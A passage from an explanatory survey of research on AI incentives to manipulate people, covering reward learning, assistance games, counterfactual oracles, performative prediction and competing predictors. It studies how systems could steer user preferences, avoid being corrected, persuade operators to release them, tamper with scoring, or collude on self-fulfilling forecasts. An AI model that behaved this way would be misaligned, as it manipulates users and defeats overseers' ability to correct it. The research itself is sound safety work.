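Suppose the assistant also earns a point on Tuesday if there is room in the cupboard, and suppose it put the jar on the counter on Monday and left it there. The jar's position on Tuesday affects the score by making room in the cupboard, which should count, and by changing what the person drinks, which should not. The calculation therefore has to treat the jar as being on the counter for the first effect and in the cupboard for the second, on the same morning.

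Outside a simulation, the designer cannot run the same situation twice and has to rely on further assumptions or on approximations such as the fixed state. A poor approximation can make the score inaccurate, but it does not restore the incentive to influence as long as the imputed values don't depend on the system's action.

### When people change easily

Removing the incentive protects people only if a system is unlikely to harm them when it isn't trying to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if such a system is unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

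They also draw on the distinction between safety and security in computing. Requiring users to type "Delete my_repo" before a program deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Requiring a secret password would prevent both accidents and attacks. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are safe but not secure in this sense, meaning that accidents rarely do harm but deliberate manipulation can.

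One example is enough to show that a variable isn't stable, but nobody has a general way to prove that one is. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also consider a user for whom the most interesting content would be radicalising. A recommender that looks for interesting posts would radicalise this user even though it has no incentive to change their beliefs. The choice of drink isn't stable either, because an assistant that is only making room in the cupboard causes three quarters of tea drinkers to switch.

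### Influence through a related variable

Armstrong and Gorman argue that a system can still behave as if it were trying to manipulate the protected variable. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. A patent describes how a game can exploit this by matching a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, blames the loss on the weapon and buys one.

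Suppose a longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good, and new players know this. Losing to a mace convinces them that maces are better. The designer marks players' ranking of the weapons as delicate and scores the game on what they would have bought if that ranking hadn't changed. But losing to a mace also teaches them how to use one, and the designer hasn't marked this knowledge as delicate.

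| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | both equally good | longsword |
| Mace | mace | mace is better | mace |
| Mace, with the original ranking imputed | mace | both equally good | never observed |

To calculate the new score, the system has to predict the last row, but it has no data on such players. Its records fit a model in which players buy whatever they rank highest, with price breaking ties. Under that model, the player in the last row buys the longsword, and the method works as intended. A model in which players buy whatever they have learned to use fits the records equally well. Under this second model, the player buys the mace, so the system goes on matching new players with mace-carrying opponents, even though the designer's diagram contains no path from the ranking to the score.

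Having a little data on the missing case can be worse than having none. Armstrong and Gorman imagine that the only players who keep their original ranking after losing to a mace are artists who buy the mace for its looks. The system would then treat everybody according to how a few artists behave.

The same thing could happen in the kitchen. When people take coffee, the level in the jar drops, so an assistant could learn to predict the log from the level instead of from the choice. If the score imputes the choice but uses the real level, putting coffee out raises the score again.

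The researchers who had proposed the incentive replied under the post, agreeing that a system without a control incentive may still influence the variable as a side effect, especially when the variable and the score are statistically dependent. They said the concept was meant to capture a system's instrumental goals, and they had added "instrumental" to its name to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues later treated the objection as part of the problem of stability and left such side effects to future work.

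A designer could also impute the player's knowledge, and then any other variable that reveals the ranking. A commenter who worked through the example observed that each addition makes the system worse at finding ways to increase purchases. If the aim is to weaken that ability, choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

Armstrong and Gorman mention a different approach, which imputes the outcome of a random future event instead of a fact about the person. For example, the score could assume that next week's lottery will draw particular numbers. Nothing the system does today affects the draw or carries any information about it, so no other variable can serve as a proxy for it.

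## Learning from a person without steering what is learned

So far, the designer has decided what earns the assistant points. An assistant can also learn its goal from the person, in which case influencing the person changes what the assistant is supposed to do.

Suppose an assistant spends a month learning whether each person prefers tea or coffee, and then earns points for serving the drink they prefer. It makes better coffee than tea, so it earns 10 points a cup from people who prefer coffee but only 4 from people who prefer tea. If it leaves people alone during that month, 60% prefer tea, and it earns an average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 points a cup. If it puts coffee out every morning that month, and three quarters of the tea drinkers come to prefer coffee, it earns an average of 0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 10 = 9.1. The assistant's record is accurate and everybody gets the drink they now like,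 but the assistant has steered people towards the preference that is easier for it to satisfy.

### Rigging a goal and influencing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their reward function, the rule that assigns their points, while already acting on it. A learning process takes the system's history (everything it has done and observed) and returns a probability for each possible reward function.

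A process is unriggable if the system's policy can't change the expected reward function. Let R̄(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after a complete history h, weighted by their probabilities. Then

Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h) is the same for every policy π

where the sum runs over all complete histories. The same must hold from any point partway through. The drinks assistant's process is riggable, because the weight on "serve coffee" is 40% if it stays silent and 85% if it puts coffee out.

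A process is uninfluenceable if the system's actions can only reveal a fact about the environment that fixes the goal. Each possible environment μ must come with its own probabilities for the reward functions, P(R | μ), such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The history affects the goal only through P(μ | h), which is what the system has found out about its environment.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's.

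| What the parents would say | Expected goal if the child asks the mother | Expected goal if the child asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | unriggable but influenceable |
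| The mother "banker", the father "doctor", for certain | banker | doctor | riggable |

When the parents answer independently, no fact about them can determine the goal. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the goal is certainly banking, so it must be banking in every world that is still possible, including this one. But if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning makes the goal in this world medicine.

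When the child knows that the parents disagree, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. The child will even give up reward to do so. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point under either reward function. The child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9, instead of 1 from asking the father, although asking her is worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal system to accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions does lead to such a loss.

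Unriggable processes can still produce very bad results. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and earns a point if white wins, or plays black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards without swapping sides. Each reward still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best to swap them, because it then earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning. The average rule for influence had a similar flaw, because it allowed the assistant to change everyone's drink as long as the overall shares stayed the same.

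Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, so both lead to the same optimal behaviour. For the parents who answer independently, the counterpart uses strange reward functions. If both would say "banker", the reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's. After the mother says "banker", these two cases average to exactly the banker's reward.

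The theorem also covers the chess program, so some uninfluenceable process would make it lose on purpose too. A designer therefore has to check both that the system can't change the facts that determine its goal and that those facts are a sensible basis for it.

### Using the goal it would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions about a reward function written on paper in an envelope. A system told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward function itself. If it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on, it can still write a reward function, but doing so doesn't change its goal.

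To apply this in general, the designer chooses a default policy. For each possible environment, the system works out what history the default policy would produce and which reward function the original learning process would derive from that history. That reward function becomes the goal in that environment, whatever the system actually does. If the default is silence, the drinks assistant must serve what each person would have come to prefer without the coffee, so it no longer gains by changing their taste.

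Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair in a small grid world based on the example of the parents. The system can walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and it loses 0.1 points for each step. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as the correct goal.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary system does | Its reward under the correct goal | Reward of the counterfactual system |
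|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", for certain | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either one equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary system wastes steps on a question whose answer it already knows, because only a spoken answer can set its goal. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids both. Until it asks, its goal stays half banker and half doctor, so it calculates that the money brings 4.9 points.

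The repair depends on the default. If the default had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted as correct. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This conflicts with the wish to correct a system after seeing how it behaves.

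### Which questions to permit

A ban on changing the record would also forbid questions, because an assistant that asks "Tea or coffee?" adds an answer that would not otherwise be there. The ban needs to distinguish questions that alter the person's taste from those that only provide evidence about it.

Suppose people answer this question truthfully 90% of the time. After hearing "coffee", the assistant should raise its probability that the person prefers coffee from 40% to 86%, and after hearing "tea" it should lower it to 7%. It will hear "coffee" 42% of the time and "tea" 58% of the time, so the average of the two estimates, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is still 40% before rounding. The answer changes the assistant's estimate, but the assistant can't choose the direction of that change by deciding to ask.

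A leading question can steer what the assistant learns if the assistant takes the answer at face value. Suppose 40% of people prefer coffee and the rest prefer tea. Everyone who prefers coffee says yes to "Coffee, as usual?", and so do half of those who prefer tea, out of politeness. Then 70% of people say yes, so by asking this question the assistant moves its expected goal from 40% coffee to 70%. If it allows for politeness, a yes raises the probability of coffee only to 57% and a no lowers it to zero, so the average is still 40%. The assistant then gains nothing by asking the leading question, and learns less than it would from a neutral one. But this correction requires an accurate model of how people answer. It also doesn't help when repeated questions change what someone likes, unless the goal refers to their taste before the questions.

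A system can also go wrong by avoiding answers. Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes a robot that has to deliver a parcel to a user's home or office. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to the home and adopts "deliver to the home" as its goal. Its route could pass the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and a user who sees the robot will correct it if necessary. Under the robot's goal, avoiding the user has an expected value of 1 and meeting them only 0.6, because they may send it to the office. The robot would therefore take a detour to avoid being seen, even if the detour lowered this value by up to 0.4.

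One solution is for the robot to learn what people think of its methods as well as its results. If asked, the user would say that the robot shouldn't avoid them. The other solution is to define the robot's goal once and for all as whatever best fits everything it will ever observe about the user. Meeting the user then raises its expected success from 0.6 to 1, so it has a reason to seek them out. Arbital considers this definition more principled but harder to use when a robot can't calculate all the probabilities. Learning about methods is more ad hoc but easier to adapt to systems with limited memory and computing power.

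### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and an assistant who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the human knows and which never changes during the game. The assistant has to learn θ to do well but can't alter it, so its learning is uninfluenceable.

Because the human and the assistant want the same thing, the assistant often has a reason to be open. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell describe an assistant that installs software on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment's expected value is −0.5, so the human should not run it. A log lets the human run it only when the installation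 worked, which raises the expected value to 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging back on, even though this reveals its failures.

However, an assistant that shares the human's goal may still not show the human everything. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if somebody could produce the second from the first, but not the first from the second, without knowing the state of the world. For example, anyone can blur a sharp photograph, but the blurred copy doesn't contain enough information to restore the original.

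They find three reasons why an optimal assistant might interfere:

- To pass on what it knows. A human is choosing among versions of CUDA, a software package, without knowing which ones work with their other programs. The assistant knows, but all it can do is remove versions from the list. It should remove the incompatible ones.
- To learn what the human wants. A human has to pick one of two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look as if it were built for graphics processing, sees which the human picks, and uses this to make later choices for them.
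- To prevent mistakes. A human has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual states the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better.

The last example relies on a model in which people choose badly more often when the options are close in value. In the version Emmons and colleagues calculate, someone choosing between options worth 1 and 0 picks the worse one 27% of the time. Readers of the summary know only that the better setting is worth 4 on average, and they choose wrongly about 2% of the time. They earn 3.93 on average, compared with 3.86 for readers of the manual. People whose choices are close to random can do better with the manual.

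In simulations of a shopping game, the assistant did best by hiding every product but one when the human chose almost at random, which amounts to choosing for the human. When the human was more rational, hiding products could still help by conveying what the assistant knew, but it also destroyed information that only the human had.

Whether removing the CUDA versions counts as interference depends on what the human knows. If they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that an optimal pair of policies without interference always exists. But the human's policy in that pair may be implausible. In the example with the two computers, the human would have to pick the first computer to signal "I prefer graphics processing",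 regardless of which computer they wanted.

Free and unlimited communication in both directions removes the first two reasons, because the assistant can say which versions are compatible and the human can say what they prefer. In practice, messages take time and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to remain even for assistants that can send text.

They also list deficiencies in their definition, which they consider minor because their results don't depend on them. The definition doesn't account for what the human already knows, so stopping someone from seeing the same version number twice can count as interference, while showing them that number again instead of something new may not. It compares an action only with other single actions, not with random mixtures of them. And for an action to count as interference, the alternative has to be more informative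 whatever the human does, including things no sensible person would do.

### People whose tastes change anyway

Assistance games of this kind assume that θ stays the same, but people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, one for each state of mind θ, and let both the person's circumstances and the assistant's actions affect the next θ. The designer then has to decide which of these reward functions count. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. The formalism can represent her preferences at both times, but it doesn't determine which the assistant should follow.

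Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Their examples include Bob, who comes to believe conspiracy theories through exposure to them, and Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | converts Bob if there is time for it to pay |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | converts Bob even if there is only one step |
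| Initial reward | the person's at the start | keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | those of the person they would have become without the system | gives up on helping people beyond their natural development; can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | often permits only inaction |
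| Myopic reward | the person's now, for the next step only | can still influence people, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | those of one state of mind that the designer selects | the designer may select the wrong one; can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | those of every state of mind the person could reach | often permits only inaction |

Derek's case is the most surprising, because the assistant has a reason to change him even though it counts only his original wishes. Those wishes favour a life as a poet, and living that life changes what he wants. The assistant would keep encouraging him even though, as a poet, he rates every step at −10. Path-specific objectives can have the same problem, since Carroll and colleagues group them with the natural shifts reward.

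Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will show clickbait, because it counts the immediate clicks but not users' later loss of trust in its recommendations. A longer horizon includes that loss, but it also gives the system time to benefit from converting Bob.

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any for which another is rated higher in one state of mind and no lower in the rest. This allows beneficial influence when all the person's possible selves agree on it. In Bob's case they disagree, because his sceptical self objects to any exposure, so the only permitted policy is inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest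 that when no useful action passes this test, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

They also argue that the right answer may depend on something the mathematics leaves out. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. The actions, ratings and changes of mind in her case have exactly the same structure as in Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. An objective that depends only on this structure must treat the two cases alike.

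Carroll and colleagues answer the possible objection that the model is incomplete by saying it would be very hard to elicit everything relevant from people as ratings. They acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly rate a change from one state of mind to another. If the functions could, Diana might approve of how her preferences changed while Bob objected to how his did.

### Which changes count

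*Constructive Alignment*, a later paper that looks more closely at how preferences change, argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. The assistant that earned 9.1 points a cup would easily meet such a standard.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population. It examines how strongly systems should follow people's current values when circumstances change, and how the answer depends on the differences and social connections between people. An assistant that closely follows each person's current tastes could slow a change under way across the whole population.

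*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift over time, whether a system should follow the shift depends on what caused it. The system should take later decisions into account if they reflect preferences people have thought through, but there is a case for keeping to the earlier judgements if people have merely stopped considering all the information in front of them. The same applies to someone whose answers to a daily questionnaire move from tea to coffee, but the log would look the same whether they had tried both and changed their mind or had grown tired of the questionnaire and started ticking the first box.

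## Scoring predictions only when nobody has read them

An AI system that publishes its predictions can influence people through the predictions alone. Suppose a newspaper prints a system's forecast of the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the paper prints no forecast, or one below 0.5, the chance of such a run is 0.2. If it prints 0.5 or more, frightened depositors try to get their money out first, and the chance rises to 0.9.

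Two forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they are still correct after people have read them. If the paper prints 0.2, the chance of a run is 0.2, and if it prints 0.9, the chance is 0.9. For a forecast p and an actual chance q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The error is 0.16 for the forecast of 0.2 and 0.09 for the forecast of 0.9. No other forecast has a lower error, so a forecaster scored on accuracy has an incentive to cause the run.

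Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster whose forecasts have no effect does best on average by stating the probability it believes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that do have an effect. In their bank example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Yet the forecast with the lowest squared error is 100%, which leads to a run 94.6% of the time. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score.

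Choosing a different scoring rule helps only in part. If there are two possible outcomes and a limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to self-consistent as they like. But such a rule has to penalise the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours either the highest or the lowest of the self-consistent forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule achieves this accuracy. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model where audits can reveal whether an expert misreported.

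Self-consistency is also a poor goal in itself. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the donation. The donor then gives one pound less than the prediction, with a minimum of £0, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives one pound more, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque affects neither prediction.

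### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose one that earns points only for answers that nobody reads:

1. Somebody asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as whether the bank has had a run by the end of the month.
2. The oracle answers, and a sealed system stores the answer.
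3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, so that nobody ever reads it. The chance of erasure is small, say 1%.
4. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the stored answer and gives the oracle its score.
5. Without an erasure, the oracle gets zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

If F is the quantity, o the answer and S a proper scoring rule, the reward is

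R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can therefore ignore every case in which people read its answer. In the remaining cases the answer can't affect F, so the oracle does best by giving the average value of F when nobody has read the answer, written E(F | erasure).

| Forecast | Chance of a run if people read it | Expected squared error if people read it | Expected squared error after an erasure |
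|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

After an erasure, the chance of a run is 0.2 whatever the oracle predicted, so the oracle predicts 0.2. The other 99% of the time, the newspaper prints this forecast and depositors stay calm. Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly worried about a very capable oracle that persuades its operators to release it. Under this design, persuasive messages don't increase the oracle's reward, because they can work only on people who read them, and the oracle gets no reward when its message is read.

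Most other rules that use a baseline need somebody to work out what would have happened without the system's influence. Here the baseline case, in which nobody reads the prediction, actually happens for about one question in a hundred, so the automated system only has to record the outcome.

This method depends on a fair draw. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes the same idea as labelling a random subset of a deployed system's cases and training on those. If the system can't predict which cases will be drawn, its behaviour on them can't differ noticeably from its behaviour on the rest. A system trained only on old records has no such guarantee, because the world may have changed since. The oracle also must not be able to influence the draw. Under a squared-error penalty, an oracle that forecasts 0.2 loses 0.16 points on average after an erasure and nothing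 when people read the forecast, so it would gain by preventing erasures.

### A version without rewards

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the same approach can work for a predictor that earns no rewards. The predictor receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever the operators erase a prediction, they add a special marker to the series. They then ask for the best prediction of the next observation, assuming the marker has just appeared. If the erasure is secure, the next observation has the same probabilities whatever the prediction was.

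The operators can also use the marker as a rough test for influence, by asking for one prediction with it and one without. For the bank, the prediction with the marker is 0.2. Without it, the predictor may give either of the two self-consistent answers, 0.2 or 0.9. A gap of 0.7 would reveal the danger, but if both predictions are 0.2, the operators don't learn that 0.9 is also self-consistent.

### Few scores, and only for some questions

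At a 1% erasure rate, one question in a hundred produces a score. An oracle that answers one question a week would get a score about once every two years, and a thousand scores would take 100,000 questions. Erasing more often speeds up learning but leaves fewer answers for people to read. Developers could train the system on old records first and then use the erased questions to correct it as conditions change.

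The automated system must also be able to find out the right answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns to answer this well only if somebody carries out the treatment when nobody has read the prediction. If doctors try treatments only after reading an encouraging prediction, there are no results against which to score the erased predictions.

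Operators can also bias the sample by choosing which erasures to keep. Suppose half of all weeks are calm, with a 5% chance of a run, and half are tense, with a 35% chance, so the average is 20%. The operators want a forecast most in tense weeks, so they cancel four out of five erasures in those weeks. Only one in six scored weeks is then tense, and an oracle that can't tell calm weeks from tense ones learns to answer 10%. The bias would be worse if the operators read each answer before deciding, because the oracle could then avoid being scored by giving answers they would want to keep.

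### Several oracles

When an answer is erased, people usually still want to know it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because its answer may influence the outcome that the automated system uses to score the first. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein add that operators with a single oracle may create the same problem by rephrasing the question. They also describe two companies, each with its own counterfactual oracle, that both ask about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own prediction, but people will still see the other oracle's prediction.

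Suppose the newspaper prints forecasts from two oracles, and depositors panic if either is 0.5 or more. Each oracle has its own 1% draw, so both forecasts go unread only once in 10,000 questions. If both oracles currently say 0.9 and the draw erases one of the forecasts, depositors still see the other 99% of the time. The chance of a run is then

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.893

Each oracle therefore learns to answer 0.893, which is still high enough to cause a panic. If both had started at 0.2, they would have stayed there. With two oracles, the high and low answers are both stable again, even though each oracle learns only from questions on which its own forecast had no effect.

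The pair would also benefit from coordinating. When both answer 0.893, each has an expected squared error of about 0.096 on its own erased questions, compared with 0.16 when both answer 0.2. Neither can gain by switching alone, since an oracle that answers 0.9 while the other answers 0.2 has an error of 0.65. But if each oracle expects the other to reason the same way, both might choose the higher forecast without communicating.

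In this example, using one shared draw to erase both forecasts together solves the problem. Every scored question then comes from a world without either forecast, and both oracles answer 0.2. However, rival companies would have to agree on the draw, and it would have to cover every version of the question that anyone might ask. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that avoiding the problem altogether requires predictions about a world where no oracles can exist, and nobody knows how to train a system to make such predictions.

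### When the unread world is unusual

As with a system that fails to switch on, people may behave oddly when an expected forecast doesn't appear. Suppose depositors are so used to the weekly forecast that a blank space in the newspaper alarms them, and the chance of a run is 0.6 in weeks when the space is blank. The oracle then correctly predicts 0.6 for weeks when nobody reads its forecast. In the other 99% of weeks, the newspaper prints 0.6, and the chance of a run rises to 0.9. The forecast causes this panic even though the oracle's score doesn't depend on it. Here too, people would be less alarmed if forecasts were often missing for ordinary reasons.

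### What the system cares about

All of this assumes that the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question. Its scores can't establish this, because an oracle that optimizes its scores on all future questions may give identical answers for years. Such an oracle has an incentive to make later questions easier by influencing the people who read its answers.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this among the problems that erasure leaves unsolved. Another is that a hostile government or AI system could gain control of the data used for scoring. An oracle that foresees this would score best by giving whatever answer the hostile party will reward. Commenters on the post disagree about how safe the automated scoring is. One objects that the scoring system is a physical machine, which a capable oracle might tamper with.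 Another replies that the risk seems much smaller when the machine only stores an answer and compares it with a separately produced label. They agree that ordinary training on single questions tends to penalise an oracle for lowering its current score to raise later ones, but this doesn't prove that training will produce an oracle with the intended goal.

### Questions about advice that people will follow

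An answer about the unread world can be wrong about the world in which people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with 26 fictional companies. They trained a small neural network to predict each company's profit, using only erased predictions. When people did read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the three relevant numbers are:

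- The network learns to predict 6, the profit after an erasure.
- When investors read this prediction, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.
- The self-consistent prediction would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The network's error fell to zero on erased questions but not on the others. An investor who wants to know the actual profit gets a figure that is too low, and more training won't correct it.

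*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises a general objection to questions that begin "assuming I never learn this answer". Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. The paper therefore uses questions about what will happen once somebody has read the answer, which brings back the problem of choosing among several self-consistent answers.

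The objection is strongest for advice. Someone who asks which repair would save the bank wants to know what will happen after they carry out the oracle's suggestion, and in the unread world nobody carries it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can answer some questions of this kind. It picks from a short list of answers that people already consider safe, and is scored after they have acted on its choice. For instance, they could fund the research project it suggests and one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its suggestion turned out. This design gives up the protection of erasure, so the oracle can still favour an answer that comes true because people hear it.

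The erasure can also be hypothetical. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a predictor how likely an event is on the assumption that its output is deleted immediately. No answers are lost this way. But if the assumption contradicts the predictor's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. Real erasures prevent this because they add cases to the data in which nobody read the prediction.

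### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lets people read predictions and act on them. People ask what would happen under each of their options, rather than what will happen, and then choose one. The predictions can still change which option people choose, but no longer the outcome of a given option.

Hudson's example is a hospital with patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A predictor scored on accuracy gets a better expected score if the hospital withholds the care, because the outcome is then easier to predict. Its expected squared error is 0.09 without the care and 0.16 with it, the same figures as for the two bank forecasts. To get the better score, it predicts that more than 90% would die even with extra care. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody can test that prediction. An earlier theorem by Othman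 and Sandholm shows that this problem is general. With a single predictor, and a score that doesn't depend on which outcomes people prefer, no decision rule can guarantee that people choose the best option.

Hudson's solution is to give each predictor its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other predictors

Here s is a proper scoring rule and pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the option that people choose. The scores always add up to zero, so if the hospital picks an option that is easier to predict, all the predictors become more accurate together and none of them gains a higher score.

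Suppose two predictors both claim that 95% of patients would die with extra care. The hospital withholds the care, and both score zero. Now suppose one of them switches to the honest figure of 20%, and the hospital acts on the more favourable prediction for each option. Patients then get the care. The honest predictor has an expected error of 0.16 and its rival 0.72, so it wins by 0.56 points. Two predictors telling the same lie are therefore not in equilibrium, because either could gain by changing its answers alone.

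Hudson proves that with two or more predictors, people choose their preferred option in every equilibrium, and each predictor is honest about that option. The theorem assumes a finite list of options and outcomes, predictors that all know the true probabilities, and people who commit in advance to judging each option by its most favourable prediction. Another theorem shows that only zero-sum scores of this form can work, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

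The predictors have less reason to be honest about options that nobody chooses. People can give them more reason by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable options, without ever having to try a disastrous one. Even with 1,000 options, people could find the best in about ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight options and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded neural networks for influencing a decision-maker. Networks trained without competition became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen option but worse across all options, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Networks that competed with copies of themselves became more accurate overall and led to better decisions. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned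 it, and when the two competitors gave slightly different predictions, competition worked faster than training that only removed the reward for manipulation. The results persisted under several changes to the setup, but Hudson acknowledges that the method still needs tests on real data and a theory for predictors with different information.

The options also have to be detailed enough. Hudson describes a diner who asks for predictions about several restaurants but not about the dishes. The predictor can still influence the meal, for example by forecasting that the diner won't enjoy it, which leads them to order something cheap. The bank is a harder case because thousands of depositors who read the same newspaper can't list their options and commit to a rule for choosing among them, as a hospital can.

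## Keeping consequences out of training

A predictor can't gain from influencing people if nobody scores it on what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor on a fixed set of past data, so that the effects of its outputs can't change the result of training. They call this property consequence invariance.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. If he were judged only on how well he explained past matches, he would gain nothing by throwing a game.

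### The requirement in words

The predictor, Q, takes a question and returns a probability. Training starts from a random network and moves it towards a fixed target, Pₙ, which is the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating a broad prior on n recorded observations. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so training only approximates them.

The informal requirement applies to three parts of training: the objective, which measures how far the predictor is from the target; the rule for updating the network; and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. None of them may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers.

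Training may still penalise the predictor for misjudging consequences. If the target is a 90% chance that a printed forecast of 0.9 would lead to a bank run, an answer of 50% counts as an error. But a run that actually takes place never raises or lowers the predictor's score.

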